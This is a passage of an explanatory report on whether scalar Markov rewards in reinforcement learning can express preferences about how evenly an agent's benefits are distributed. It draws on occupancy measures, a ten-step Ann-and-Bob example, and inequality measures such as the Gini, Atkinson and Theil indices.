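# Can preferences about how evenly an agent distributes its effects be captured by scalar reward?

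## Rewards, occupancy and what it means to express a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible on average. Developers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and language models.

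People often care how an agent's benefits and harms are distributed across people, times and possible outcomes, as well as how large they are. A hospital's scheduling program may cut the average wait while patients from one district wait longer than before. A dam controller may release the right amount of water over the year but leave the fields dry in July. Economists have studied such preferences about evenness for about a century. Whether a sum of rewards can capture them depends on the kind of sum.

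### The decision process

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The process is called "Markov" because the state already contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

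A run is a complete sequence of states and actions, $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ (the technical literature mostly calls it a trajectory or a history). The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions, and it may involve chance. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while other policies also use what happened earlier in the run. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that policies with memory bring no gain in the ordinary problem of maximizing a sum of rewards, because some stationary policy is always optimal. This need not hold for other goals.

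A Markov reward is a number $R(s,a,s')$ that depends only on the latest state, action and next state. Adding up the rewards of a run gives its return, and averaging the return over all the runs that a policy might produce gives the policy's expected return:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\left[G(\xi)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. If every run stops after a fixed number of steps, $\gamma$ can equal 1, which gives rewards at every step the same weight.

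### Why expected return is linear

Suppose that someone counts how often a policy makes each transition, on average over runs, and gives later transitions the discounted weight. The result is the policy's occupancy measure, which Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define as

$$m_\pi(s,a,s')=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a,\;s_{t+1}=s').$$

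Expected return depends on the policy only through this list of numbers, and the proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\\
&=\sum_t \gamma^t\sum_{s,a,s'}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a,\,s_{t+1}=s')\,R(s,a,s')\\
&=\sum_{s,a,s'}R(s,a,s')\,m_\pi(s,a,s') \;=\; R\cdot m_\pi .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the linearity of expectation. The second writes out each expectation, and the third changes the order of summation and collects the terms that multiply the same reward. Changing the order is valid if rewards are bounded and either $\gamma$ is below 1 or the runs are finite. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give the same derivation for pairs of state and action. They also multiply the occupancy by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a probability distribution without changing the ranking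 of policies.

The expression $R\cdot m_\pi$ is an inner product. It works like a shop bill with no bulk discounts, where the reward gives the prices, the occupancy measure gives the quantities, and the total is the sum of price times quantity. Nearly every difficulty in rewarding evenness arises because the tenth unit of help to the same person adds exactly as much as the first, whereas someone who cares about evenness usually wants it to add less.

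Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every Markov reward. Now suppose the agent picks a policy at random before the run, choosing $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. The occupancy of this mixture is $p\,m_{\pi_1}+(1-p)\,m_{\pi_2}$, so its expected return is $p\,J(\pi_1)+(1-p)\,J(\pi_2)$. The mixture can never have a higher expected return than the better of the two policies, even though a person may find the compromise more attractive.

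*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each occupancy measure as a point in space and shows that the attainable points form a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies, which leave nothing to chance. A reward defines a direction in that space, and the best policies are those whose points lie furthest along it. Some corner is always among the furthest points, and a point in the middle of an edge or face can be optimal only by tying with the corners around it. Policies that share between people often have points in the middle.

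A nonlinear occupancy objective instead ranks policies by $f(m_\pi)$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function and $m_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure. One of Milosevic and Scherf's examples is the entropy of the occupancy measure, which is high when an agent spreads its visits widely over states and actions. They note that dynamic programming, the classical way to solve decision processes, no longer applies to such objectives.

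### The reward hypothesis and two senses of "express"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis began as a way to organise thinking about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis in economics, and not as a doctrine. But when it is read as a precise claim, it can be false. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) take it to mean that for any preference over probability distributions of runs, there is a reward, with a discount that may vary from transition to transition, that ranks all policies as the preference does.

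Requiring a reward to rank all policies as the preference does is a strong condition. Under a weaker one, a reward could count as expressing a preference if the policy the preference ranks first also has the highest expected return, however the reward orders the others. The weaker condition would be enough if training always ended at the best policy.

On the weaker reading, though, the question is almost trivial. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any stationary, deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. One such reward gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. But writing this reward requires already knowing the best policy, and the reward doesn't show why that policy is best.

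Training also seldom finds the best policy. In Skalse and Abate's example of a robotics problem, a global optimum is typically out of reach, and the learning algorithm returns one of many imperfect policies. Which one it returns depends on how the reward ranks them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid world, four squares by three, that contains a goal and a fire. Someone who describes the task only as "reach the goal as quickly as possible" has not distinguished an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at the start forever. Both fail, but only the first does damage. Similarly, a designer who wants an even split, and will not get a perfect one, needs the reward to rank a split of six to four above a split of nine to one.

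An intermediate option is to sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This is one of three notions of a task that Abel and colleagues study, along with orderings of policies and orderings of runs. Subramani and colleagues prefer the full ordering of policies because the two-way sorting ignores all differences within each class. They add that the full ordering matches the usual question in decision theory of which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

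Bowling and colleagues object that if a goal can be any ranking of behaviours, pursuing it can amount to carrying out a behaviour that someone has already specified. They would rather start with preferences over what happens and derive the ranking of policies from those. For evenness, both approaches give the same ranking, because the preference concerns what people receive, which depends only on the runs a policy produces and their probabilities. This section therefore mainly uses the strong standard, under which a reward expresses a preference if expected return orders every pair of policies as the preference does, including ties.

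### Ann and Bob

This is about the smallest case in which evenness matters. An agent acts for ten steps, without discounting, and at each step gives one unit of help to either Ann or Bob. The process has one state and two actions. Each person's total is the help they receive over the whole run, so the two totals always add up to ten. Five policies are enough to illustrate the problem.

| Policy | Totals that can occur (Ann, Bob) | Expected totals | Smaller of the two expected totals | Expected amount for the worse-off person |
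|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ann | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always Bob | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh coin: a fair toss at each step | anything from (10, 0) to (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | about 3.77 |
| One coin: a fair toss at the start decides all ten steps | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Alternation: Ann, Bob, Ann, Bob and so on | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The figure of 3.77 comes from counting the ways ten tosses can fall. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences, and only 252 of them, about a quarter, split the help five to five. On average Ann's total differs from five by 1,260/1,024, or about 1.23, so the worse-off person gets about 5 − 1.23 = 3.77. Over longer runs the fresh coin comes proportionally closer to alternation. With a thousand steps, the worse-off person gets about 487 units on average, compared with an even share of 500. With one coin, the worse-off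 person gets nothing, however long the run.

With one state and two actions, the occupancy measure is the pair of expected totals, the number of times the agent is expected to help each person. If helping Ann earns a reward of $a$ and helping Bob earns $b$, the expected returns of the five policies are $10a$ for the first, $10b$ for the second, and $5a+5b$ for each of the other three. Those three policies have the same expected return for every choice of $a$ and $b$, even though their runs look very different. The example also shows how little the weaker sense of "express" can require. If $a=b=1$, alternation has the highest expected return of any policy, but so does giving everything to Ann.

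Two of these three policies need memory, because the agent has to remember either the opening toss or whose turn it is. Subramani and colleagues prove that two stationary policies share an occupancy measure only if they produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so at most one of the three could be stationary. In a single state, a stationary policy amounts to tossing a coin with a fixed bias at each step, and only a fair coin gives the occupancy (5, 5). Policies with memory can behave very differently and still share an occupancy measure, and a reward that also has memory can distinguish them.

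The match between the three policies also depends on the discount factor and on what the state records. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternation that begins with Ann gives her about 53 per cent of the discounted help, because her units always come one step sooner. If the state records who received the last unit, the three policies no longer match, even without discounting. The single coin never produces a switch from one person to the other, alternation produces one at every step after the first, and the fresh coin produces one about half the time, so a Markov reward could be given for switches. Whether a reward can express a preference therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

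### Evenness before and after chance

The last two columns of the table answer different questions. Ex ante evenness is evenness of the totals that each person can expect before chance has done its work: first average each person's total over runs, then ask how even the averages are. Ex post evenness is evenness of the totals that people actually receive: first ask how even each run is, then average over runs. With the smaller total as a rough measure, and $X_A$ and $X_B$ for Ann's and Bob's totals, the two quantities are

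$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}[X_A],\,\mathbb{E}[X_B]\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min(X_A,X_B)\right].$$

The second cannot exceed the first, since in each run the smaller total is no larger than Ann's and no larger than Bob's. The gap between them measures how much of the evenness exists only in expectation. It is zero for alternation, about 1.23 for the fresh coin, and the full five units for one coin.

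Subramani and colleagues draw essentially the same distinction, calling a nonlinear function "inner" if it is applied before taking the expectation and "outer" if it is applied after. The two are easy to confuse. Skalse and Abate discuss a goal called MaxMin, which ranks policies by the smallest of several expected returns. They illustrate it with an agent that must choose between two kinds of reward, much like the choice between Ann and Bob, and remark that the optimal choice may depend on how much of each kind the agent has collected so far. That is true of evenness within each run, which is why alternating beats flipping a fresh coin. But MaxMin as they define it uses expected returns, so it is an ex ante goal, and in a choice this simple, a policy that flips a fresh fair coin each time and has no memory does as well as any other.

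The two kinds of evenness differ most on the single coin toss at the start. The toss is as good as alternation when judged ex ante, but no better than giving everything to Ann when judged ex post. Yet it gave Bob an equal chance of getting everything, and the economist Peter Diamond based a well-known objection on the idea that such a chance has value.

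## Saying what should be even, and choosing a measure of it

Before measuring evenness, a designer has to decide whether to judge people's chances or their results, whom to compare, what quantity to compare, and over what period. Mathematics does not settle these choices, and each one can change which policy counts as more even.

### Even among whom, in what, and for how long

Suppose an online service distributes help among its accounts, and two people have 10 units each. If one of them opens a second account and splits the units 9 and 1, the service records (10, 9, 1). Measured inequality rises, although both people are as well off as before. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, use this example and prove that no measure can both be immune to such splitting and satisfy the transfer principle, under which moving an amount from a better-off to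 a worse-off person, without reversing their order, reduces inequality. A single person with one unit could appear as (0.5, 0.5) or as (0.9, 0.1). Immunity requires the measure to rate the two lists as equally unequal, but the transfer principle requires it to rate (0.9, 0.1) as more unequal. Since changing the formula cannot resolve this conflict, the designer has to find out who is behind the accounts.

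Households raise a milder version of the same problem. Economists usually divide a household's income by its number of "equivalent adults", which can depend on size, ages and health, and then weight each household by its share of the population (Cowell 2006, *Inequality*).

The choice of quantity matters just as much, especially when the same facts can be described as a benefit or a harm. Suppose a hospital sees 90 per cent of patients from one district on time and 80 per cent from another, and a reform raises these figures to 98 and 94. The ratio between the on-time rates falls from 1.13 to 1.04, so the benefit is spread more evenly. But the late rates fall from 10 and 20 per cent to 2 and 6, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3 and the harm is spread less evenly. Anyone who measures evenness by ratios has to choose between the on-time and late rates. The gap in percentage points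 avoids this problem because it falls from 10 to 4 for both.

Evenness depends on the period over which it is measured. Alternating between Ann and Bob is as uneven as possible at each step but perfectly even over any two consecutive steps. If someone wants each step to be even, and the agent can divide each step's help, that preference is easy to reward because the latest transition contains everything relevant. Evenness over a whole run is harder to reward. What people received before the run began may also matter. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal population ethics*, study a principle under which the well-being of people who have already died does not affect the ranking of the remaining options. The resulting rules still use whole lifetimes, so a living person's past counts. An agent that starts work in the middle of people's lives could likewise ignore those it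 can no longer affect and credit the others with what they already have.

The rest of this section considers a single list of totals, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, with mean $\mu$. The totals may be what people receive in one run or what they can expect to receive before it starts. How to combine these two views is a separate problem.

### The axioms

An inequality index turns the list into a number, with zero for perfect equality. Economists choose among indices by asking which general principles, or axioms, each one satisfies. The main axioms follow. Separability usually applies to the ranking of whole distributions as better or worse, and the others apply to the index.

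| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | It makes no difference who holds which amount | (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally unequal |
| Transfer principle | A transfer from richer to poorer that keeps their order lowers inequality | (8, 2) is less unequal than (9, 1) |
| Replication | Copying the whole population changes nothing | (9, 1) and (9, 9, 1, 1) are equally unequal |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying every total by the same number changes nothing | (9, 1) and (18, 2) are equally unequal |
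| Translation invariance | Adding the same amount to every total changes nothing | (9, 1) and (19, 11) are equally unequal |
| Separability over people | People whose totals are the same in both options have no influence on the ranking | If (4, 4) is better than (2, 8) for Ann and Bob, it is so whatever Carol has |
| Subgroup decomposability | Inequality is a weighted sum of inequality within groups, plus inequality between group means | Inequality in a city splits into parts within and between districts |

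An inequality measure cannot be both scale and translation invariant and still satisfy the transfer principle. If it had both properties, subtracting 1 from each total in (9, 1) to get (8, 0), then dividing by 8 to get (1, 0), would leave inequality unchanged. Every other unequal pair reduces to (1, 0) in the same way, so all unequal pairs would be equally unequal and the transfer principle would fail. Cowell is not convinced that scale invariance suits every case, because a change in income shares that counts as reducing inequality in a poor society might not do so in a rich one. For an artificial agent, if the designer measures "help" from an arbitrary baseline, ratios between totals mean very little, so translation invariance is the safer choice.

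The transfer principle is the closest thing the field has to an agreed requirement, though whether people accept it when asked is an empirical question. Some recent indices are deliberately designed to allow violations of it. *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) develops a family of indices with a parameter for aversion to stratification, the separation of a society into layers. The transfer principle can fail under any degree of this aversion. Without the aversion, it holds weakly, which means that a transfer from richer to poorer never raises inequality but may leave it unchanged.

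The axioms alone settle many comparisons. The Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by each fraction of the population, counted from the poorest up. If two distributions have the same mean and one curve lies above the other, every index that satisfies the transfer principle ranks them the same way, as Cowell explains. When the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the index. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, asks whether (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1) is more unequal. Their curves cross, because the poorest person holds 3 per cent of the total in the first list and 8 per cent in the second, while the poorer half holds 35 per cent in the first and 15 per cent in the second. In the second list, a larger part of the total would have to change hands to reach equality, but in the first, one person bears the whole disadvantage while everybody else does well.

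### The equally distributed equivalent

An agent that only minimises an inequality index may learn to level down. The index is zero at (1, 1) and above zero at (9, 5), where both people are far better off. Most of the theory therefore uses a welfare function $W$, which turns the list of totals into one score. Under the axiom of monotonicity, $W$ rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

The two approaches meet in the equally distributed equivalent, the idea at the centre of Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*. It is the amount $e$ which, given to everyone, would be as good as the actual distribution:

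$$W(e,e,\dots,e)=W(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_n).$$

If $W$ satisfies the transfer principle, $e$ never exceeds the mean $\mu$, and the proportion lost, $1-e/\mu$, serves as an index of inequality. Rearranging gives $e=\mu\,(1-\text{inequality})$, so welfare is the product of an efficiency factor and an equality factor. Craig and Sher (2026) use this product in *Tax Salience* to study what happens when a government makes taxes easier to notice. They find that equality always falls, while efficiency can rise or fall.

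A welfare function also forces the designer to be consistent. Wei describes someone who prefers (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and the total is larger. These preferences are circular, so no score can reproduce them. With the geometric mean as the equivalent, (5, 9) is worth 6.71, (6, 7) is worth 6.48, and (6, 6) is worth 6. With the harmonic mean, which puts more weight on the poorer person, (6, 7) comes first at 6.46 and (5, 9) second at 6.43. A designer can reasonably choose either order.

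### From separability to Atkinson's index

Which welfare functions are there to choose from? Separability over people narrows the field sharply. For three or more people, a theorem that goes back to the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman shows that a continuous, monotone and separable ranking always has an additive form. With symmetry it is

$$W(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i),$$

with the same increasing function $f$ for everybody. The proof works by building a measuring scale. Take a small fixed gain for Carol. Find how far Ann's total must rise from some starting point to be worth exactly as much, then how far it must rise again, and so on. By separability these steps do not depend on what Bob has, so they mark out a scale for Ann on which equal distances have equal value. The same procedure gives Bob a scale, and continuity allows steps as small as one likes. Adding up everyone's position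 on these scales reproduces the ranking. With only two people there is nobody to hold fixed, and separability adds nothing to monotonicity.

The transfer principle requires $f$ to be strictly concave, so that each further unit to the same person adds less than the one before. What remains is to choose its shape, and here scale invariance does nearly all the work. Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, gives the derivation. If only ratios matter, the rate at which welfare trades a unit for one person against a unit for another must stay the same when all totals grow by a factor $t$:

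$$\frac{f'(x)}{f'(y)}=\frac{f'(tx)}{f'(ty)}\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives

$$\frac{x f''(x)}{f'(x)}=\frac{y f''(y)}{f'(y)}.$$

The left side depends only on $x$ and the right side only on $y$, so both equal a constant, which we can write as $-\varepsilon$. It follows that $f'(x)$ is proportional to $x^{-\varepsilon}$, so $f$ is a power of $x$, or the logarithm if $\varepsilon=1$. The equivalent and Atkinson's index are then

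$$e_\varepsilon(x)=\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}},\qquad A_\varepsilon(x)=1-\frac{e_\varepsilon(x)}{\mu},$$

with the geometric mean as the equivalent at $\varepsilon=1$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures aversion to inequality. If Ann has nine units and Bob has one, a small gain for Bob is worth nine times as much as the same gain for Ann at $\varepsilon=1$, and 81 times as much at $\varepsilon=2$.

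Changing $\varepsilon$ can reverse which of Wei's two lists counts as more unequal. At $\varepsilon=1$ the index is 0.27 for (10, 10, 10, 1) and 0.45 for (10, 1, 1, 1). At $\varepsilon=2$ the two are exactly equal, at 0.60. At $\varepsilon=3$ the index is 0.75 for the first list and 0.65 for the second.

Computer scientists have adopted this package with small changes. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) uses the Debreu–Gorman result to choose welfare measures for automated decisions. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adds an axiom that doubling every total doubles the score, which leaves only power means such as $e_\varepsilon$. It also measures harms separately, as "malfare", using a power mean with an exponent of at least 1, so the equivalent is at or above the average. For example, with an exponent of 2, harms of 9 and 1 are as bad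 as harms of about 6.4 each.

At $\varepsilon=1$ or above, a single person with a total of zero brings the equivalent down to zero, whatever anyone else has. If one person in a million has a total of zero under every policy, all policies score equally badly. The formula also doesn't allow negative totals. Requiring translation invariance instead of scale invariance avoids both problems and leads to $f(x)=-e^{-\kappa x}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $\kappa>0$ sets the aversion. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm introduced the corresponding indices in 1976.

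### Weighting by rank: the Gini and maximin

The best-known index does not belong to this family. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two people's totals, divided by the mean:

$$\text{Gini}(x)=\frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n |x_i-x_j| .$$

Its natural welfare function is $\mu\,(1-\text{Gini})$, which turns out to be a weighted average of the totals in order of size. With two people the poorer has a weight of 3/4 and the richer 1/4; with three the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, gave the general version its name. Writing $x_{(1)}$ for the smallest total, $x_{(2)}$ for the next and so on,

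$$W(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,x_{(i)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1.$$

The transfer principle holds if the weights fall strictly from each rank to the next. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) describes a subfamily, the extended Gini functions, in which a single number $k$ sets all the weights. For (9, 1), the score is 5 at $k=2$ (the plain average), 3 at $k=3$ (the ordinary Gini), and 2 at $k=4$.

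Putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives maximin, which scores a distribution by its smallest total. Atkinson's equivalent approaches the same value as $\varepsilon$ grows without limit. Maximin satisfies the transfer principle only weakly, because a transfer between two people who are both above the bottom does not change the score. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off first, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* lists leximin as separable but not continuous, so the Debreu–Gorman theorem does not apply to it.

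Many people find maximin too strict, since it rules out any sacrifice by the worst-off person, however small and however many others would gain. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) looks for rules that avoid both this and the opposite fault, in which many tiny gains can outweigh any loss to someone at the bottom. Rules that combine a concave function with weights that grow by a constant factor towards the worst-off can protect the worst-off against any number of small claims, but they violate the paper's principle that large enough numbers should sometimes count.

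Rank weights conflict with separability. Ann and Bob can have either (2, 8) or (4, 4), and we score the results for them and Carol with the three-person Gini weights. If Carol has nothing, (2, 8) scores 1.56 and (4, 4) scores 1.78, so the even split is better. If Carol has 10, the scores are 4.89 and 4.67, so the uneven split is better. Carol's total is the same in both options, but it determines whether Bob is the best-off person or second when he has 8, and so how much his loss counts when he drops to 4.

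Some critics of separability think this is how it should be. The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested measuring inequality from the position of those who have less, by comparing each person with the best-off or with the average of everyone better off. A sum with one term per person cannot include such comparisons. Defenders reply that the welfare of people whom a decision does not touch should not affect it. *From separability to unweighted sum* (2000) finds the case for separability compelling, then adds an axiom about individuals that turns the sum of $f(x_i)$ into a plain sum of utilities. Under that view, evenness of income can still matter, but only because extra money benefits the rich less, and evenness of well-being does not matter. A more practical defence is that a separable rule needs less information. A scheduling agent for one hospital can apply it without knowing how patients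 in the rest of the country are doing, whereas a rule that uses national ranks requires that knowledge.

Someone who accepts rank weights still needs a reason to choose the Gini's. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei, 2026) derives the Gini ordering from six axioms about Lorenz curves. Two of them concern mixing curves, either vertically, by averaging the shares that each fraction of the population holds, or horizontally, by averaging the fractions of the population that hold each share. They require that mixing two curves with the same third curve, in either way, never changes their ranking. The other four require the ranking to be complete, continuous and nontrivial, and never to place a higher curve below a lower one. A ranking that satisfies all six must go by the area under the curve, which is what the Gini measures. Because the mixtures are of curves and not of lotteries,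 the theorem has no bearing on risk. Rolf Aaberge had proposed a similar proof earlier, but Wei found counterexamples to its intermediate steps. In these counterexamples, the weight on the very poorest grows without bound.

The Gini is also not very sensitive to concentration at the top. In *Higher-order Gini indices*, Han, Wang and Wu (2025) point out that since 2010 the Gini for household wealth in China has been close to those of Canada and the United Kingdom, even though the richest 1 per cent in China hold a larger share. Their alternative draws $n$ people at random instead of two and divides the expected gap between the richest and the poorest of them by $n$ times the mean. With ten people per draw, China's figure rises above those of Canada and the United Kingdom and approaches that of the United States.

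### Splitting inequality into groups

A designer may want to know how much of the unevenness lies between districts and how much within them. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived every index that allows an exact split into a weighted sum of inequality within groups and a term for the differences between group means. If the index is also scale-invariant, there is only one family, with one parameter $\alpha$. Economists call it generalised entropy:

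$$I_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha^2-\alpha}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right].$$

A group with $n_j$ members and mean $\mu_j$ gets the weight $(n_j/n)(\mu_j/\mu)^\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ the formula has limits, which are the mean log deviation and the Theil index:

$$I_0=-\frac1n\sum_i\ln\frac{x_i}{\mu},\qquad I_1=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{x_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{x_i}{\mu}.$$

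The mean log deviation weights each group by its share of the population, while the Theil index weights each group by its share of the total amount. Suppose one district has two people with totals of 9 and 1, and another has two people with totals of 2 each. The mean log deviation for all four people is 0.357. Inequality within the first district contributes 0.255, inequality within the second contributes nothing, and the gap between the districts' means contributes 0.101.

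Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, finds that the wrong weights can make the between-group part of inequality negative, which is meaningless, in the smallest nontrivial case, a group of two people and a group of one. Take (0, 5) in one group and a single 5 in the other. The Theil index for all three people is 0.405, but weighting each group by its population assigns 0.462 to inequality within the first group. That leaves −0.057 between the groups, although their means are 2.5 and 5. Weighting each group by its share of the total gives 0.347 within groups and 0.059 between them.

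Atkinson's indices are transformations of generalised entropy, with $\varepsilon=1-\alpha$ for $\alpha$ below 1. They do not split exactly, but they have a weaker property called subgroup consistency, which means that if inequality rises in one group and falls in none, while group sizes and means stay fixed, overall inequality rises. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* notes that the Gini lacks even this property. Suppose one clinic gives its three patients 1, 10 and 10 hours of care, and another gives its two patients 5 each. If the first clinic changes its hours to 2, 7 and 12, its own Gini rises from 0.286 to 0.317, but the Gini for all five patients falls from 0.297 to 0.284. A manager who rewarded each clinic for a lower Gini would penalise this change even though it lowers the overall Gini.

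The problem arises because the two clinics' ranges overlap. The first clinic has three patients and its total stays at 21 hours, so its Gini depends only on the gap between the highest and the lowest, which grows from 9 hours to 10. In the combined population, the clinic's middle patient ranks fourth of five, so moving from 10 hours to 7 narrows the gaps with everyone below. Komarova reports that Peter Lambert and André Decoster defend the leftover term in the Gini's decomposition as a reflection of the index's sensitivity to overlap, not as a defect of the formula. Someone who cares about where people stand in the whole population may want that sensitivity. Komarova also discusses a decomposition of the Gini by Heikkuri and Schief (2026), which rests on different axioms and divides the index differently.

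Shorrocks's conditions still exclude the Gini when they are relaxed a little. In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (1984), he required only that overall inequality can be computed from each group's size, mean and inequality, and obtained transformations of the same indices. In *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures* (1999), Foster and Shneyerov obtained a wider class by using a generalised mean, instead of the arithmetic mean, as each group's average.

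### Nine to one against five to five

The measures are easiest to compare on a single choice. An agent can leave Ann with 9 units and Bob with 1, or leave each with 5. For the even split, every index is 0 and every equivalent is 5.

| Measure | Inequality of (9, 1) | Equal amount as good as (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.40 | 3 |
| Atkinson, $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.40 | 3 |
| Atkinson, $\varepsilon=2$ | 0.64 | 1.8 |
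| Maximin | 0.80 | 1 |
| Mean log deviation | 0.51 | 3 |
| Theil | 0.37 | none in Atkinson's family |

For the Gini, the two differences of 8 add up to 16, and dividing by $2\times 4\times 5$ gives 0.4. Atkinson's equivalent at $\varepsilon=1$ is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{9\times1}=3$, so the index is $1-3/5=0.4$. At $\varepsilon=2$ the equivalent is the harmonic mean, $2/(1/9+1)=1.8$. The Gini and Atkinson's index at $\varepsilon=1$ match here by coincidence; for (8, 2) they are 0.3 and 0.2.

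The last column is the most useful for choosing a measure because it turns an abstract parameter into a question a person can answer. At $\varepsilon=1$, (9, 1) is only as good as 3 each, so the designer would give up as many as four of the ten units to make the split even. Someone who would take 2 each over (9, 1), but not 1.8 each, has an aversion between about 1.75 and 2.

### Adding over people, over groups and over steps

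The word "additive" has three senses in this report. A welfare function is additive over people if it is a sum with one term per person, as in the Debreu–Gorman theorem. An inequality index is additive over subgroups if, as in Shorrocks's decomposition, it equals a weighted sum of the inequality within each subgroup plus a term for the inequality between them. In reinforcement learning, a return is additive over steps if it is a sum with one term per step.

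Fine compares additivity over people with additivity over subgroups and finds them close but not identical. Under scale invariance, additivity over people allows fewer functions, since the Theil index can be decomposed by subgroup but has no corresponding Atkinson welfare function. The two properties allow the same functions if welfare may also include a term that depends on the overall total. Neither property makes an objective additive over steps.

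The ten steps of help for Ann and Bob are enough to prove this. Let $f$ be any strictly concave function, and score a run by $f(x_A)+f(x_B)$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two totals. Suppose that some list of step rewards, which may even change with time, adds up to this score in every run. Now take alternation together with its mirror image, in which Bob goes first. Between them, these two runs contain every step once with help for Ann and once with help for Bob. So do the runs "always Ann" and "always Bob". The two pairs must therefore have the same combined score:

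$$4f(5)=2f(0)+2f(10).$$

But strict concavity means that $f(5)$ is greater than the average of $f(0)$ and $f(10)$, so no such rewards exist. With the square root as $f$, for example, the left side is 8.94 and the right side is 6.32.

Taking logarithms can hide the problem. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) uses the geometric mean of people's long-run totals as its main example. The logarithm of that mean is, up to a constant factor, $\ln x_A+\ln x_B$. This is a sum over people, but not over steps, because each term depends on one person's total for the whole run. Applying the concave function at every step does not help either. Each step gives one person a unit and the other nothing, so every step would earn $f(1)+f(0)$ and all policies would have the same score.

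The value of a unit depends on what its recipient already has. If Ann has received all of the first five units, the next one adds 1 to the square-root score if it goes to Bob but only 0.21 if it goes to her. If Bob has received the first five, the figures are reversed. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point with a rank-weighted welfare function, under which the best action in a given state can change with the rewards each person has already accumulated.

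## Testing whether an ordinary reward can express the preference

After deciding what should be even and how to measure evenness, a designer still has to find out whether ordinary training, which uses a Markov reward, can pursue it. Because expected return is linear, the designer can test this with arithmetic alone.

### The mixing test

Take the agent that helps either Ann or Bob at each of ten steps. Suppose the designer considers totals of (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, and (5, 5) better than either. With rewards of $a$ for helping Ann and $b$ for helping Bob, the two extremes earn $10a$ and $10b$, so the first judgement requires $a=b$. The fresh coin, tossed at every step, then earns

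$$5a+5b=\tfrac12(10a)+\tfrac12(10b)=10a.$$

The reward therefore gives the fresh coin the same value as the two extremes, but the designer ranks it above them because its expected totals are (5, 5) ex ante and, ex post, both people receive something in 1,022 of its 1,024 equally likely runs. No choice of $a$ and $b$ matches the designer's ranking.

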